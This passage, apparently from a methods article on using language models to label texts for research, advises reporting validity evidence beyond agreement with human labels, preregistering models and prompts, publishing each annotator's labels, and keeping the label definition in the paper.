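- evidence of validity other than agreement with human labels

Researchers can make the fourth item more credible by registering their models and prompts before the analysis. If they publish each annotator's labels, not just the majority label, other researchers can repeat the correction with a different standard.

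The definition belongs in the paper even if the model labels better with a shorter prompt. Desai and colleagues argue that the definition's main purpose is to let people check whether the labels measure what the researchers intended. They also advise researchers to label some of the texts themselves.
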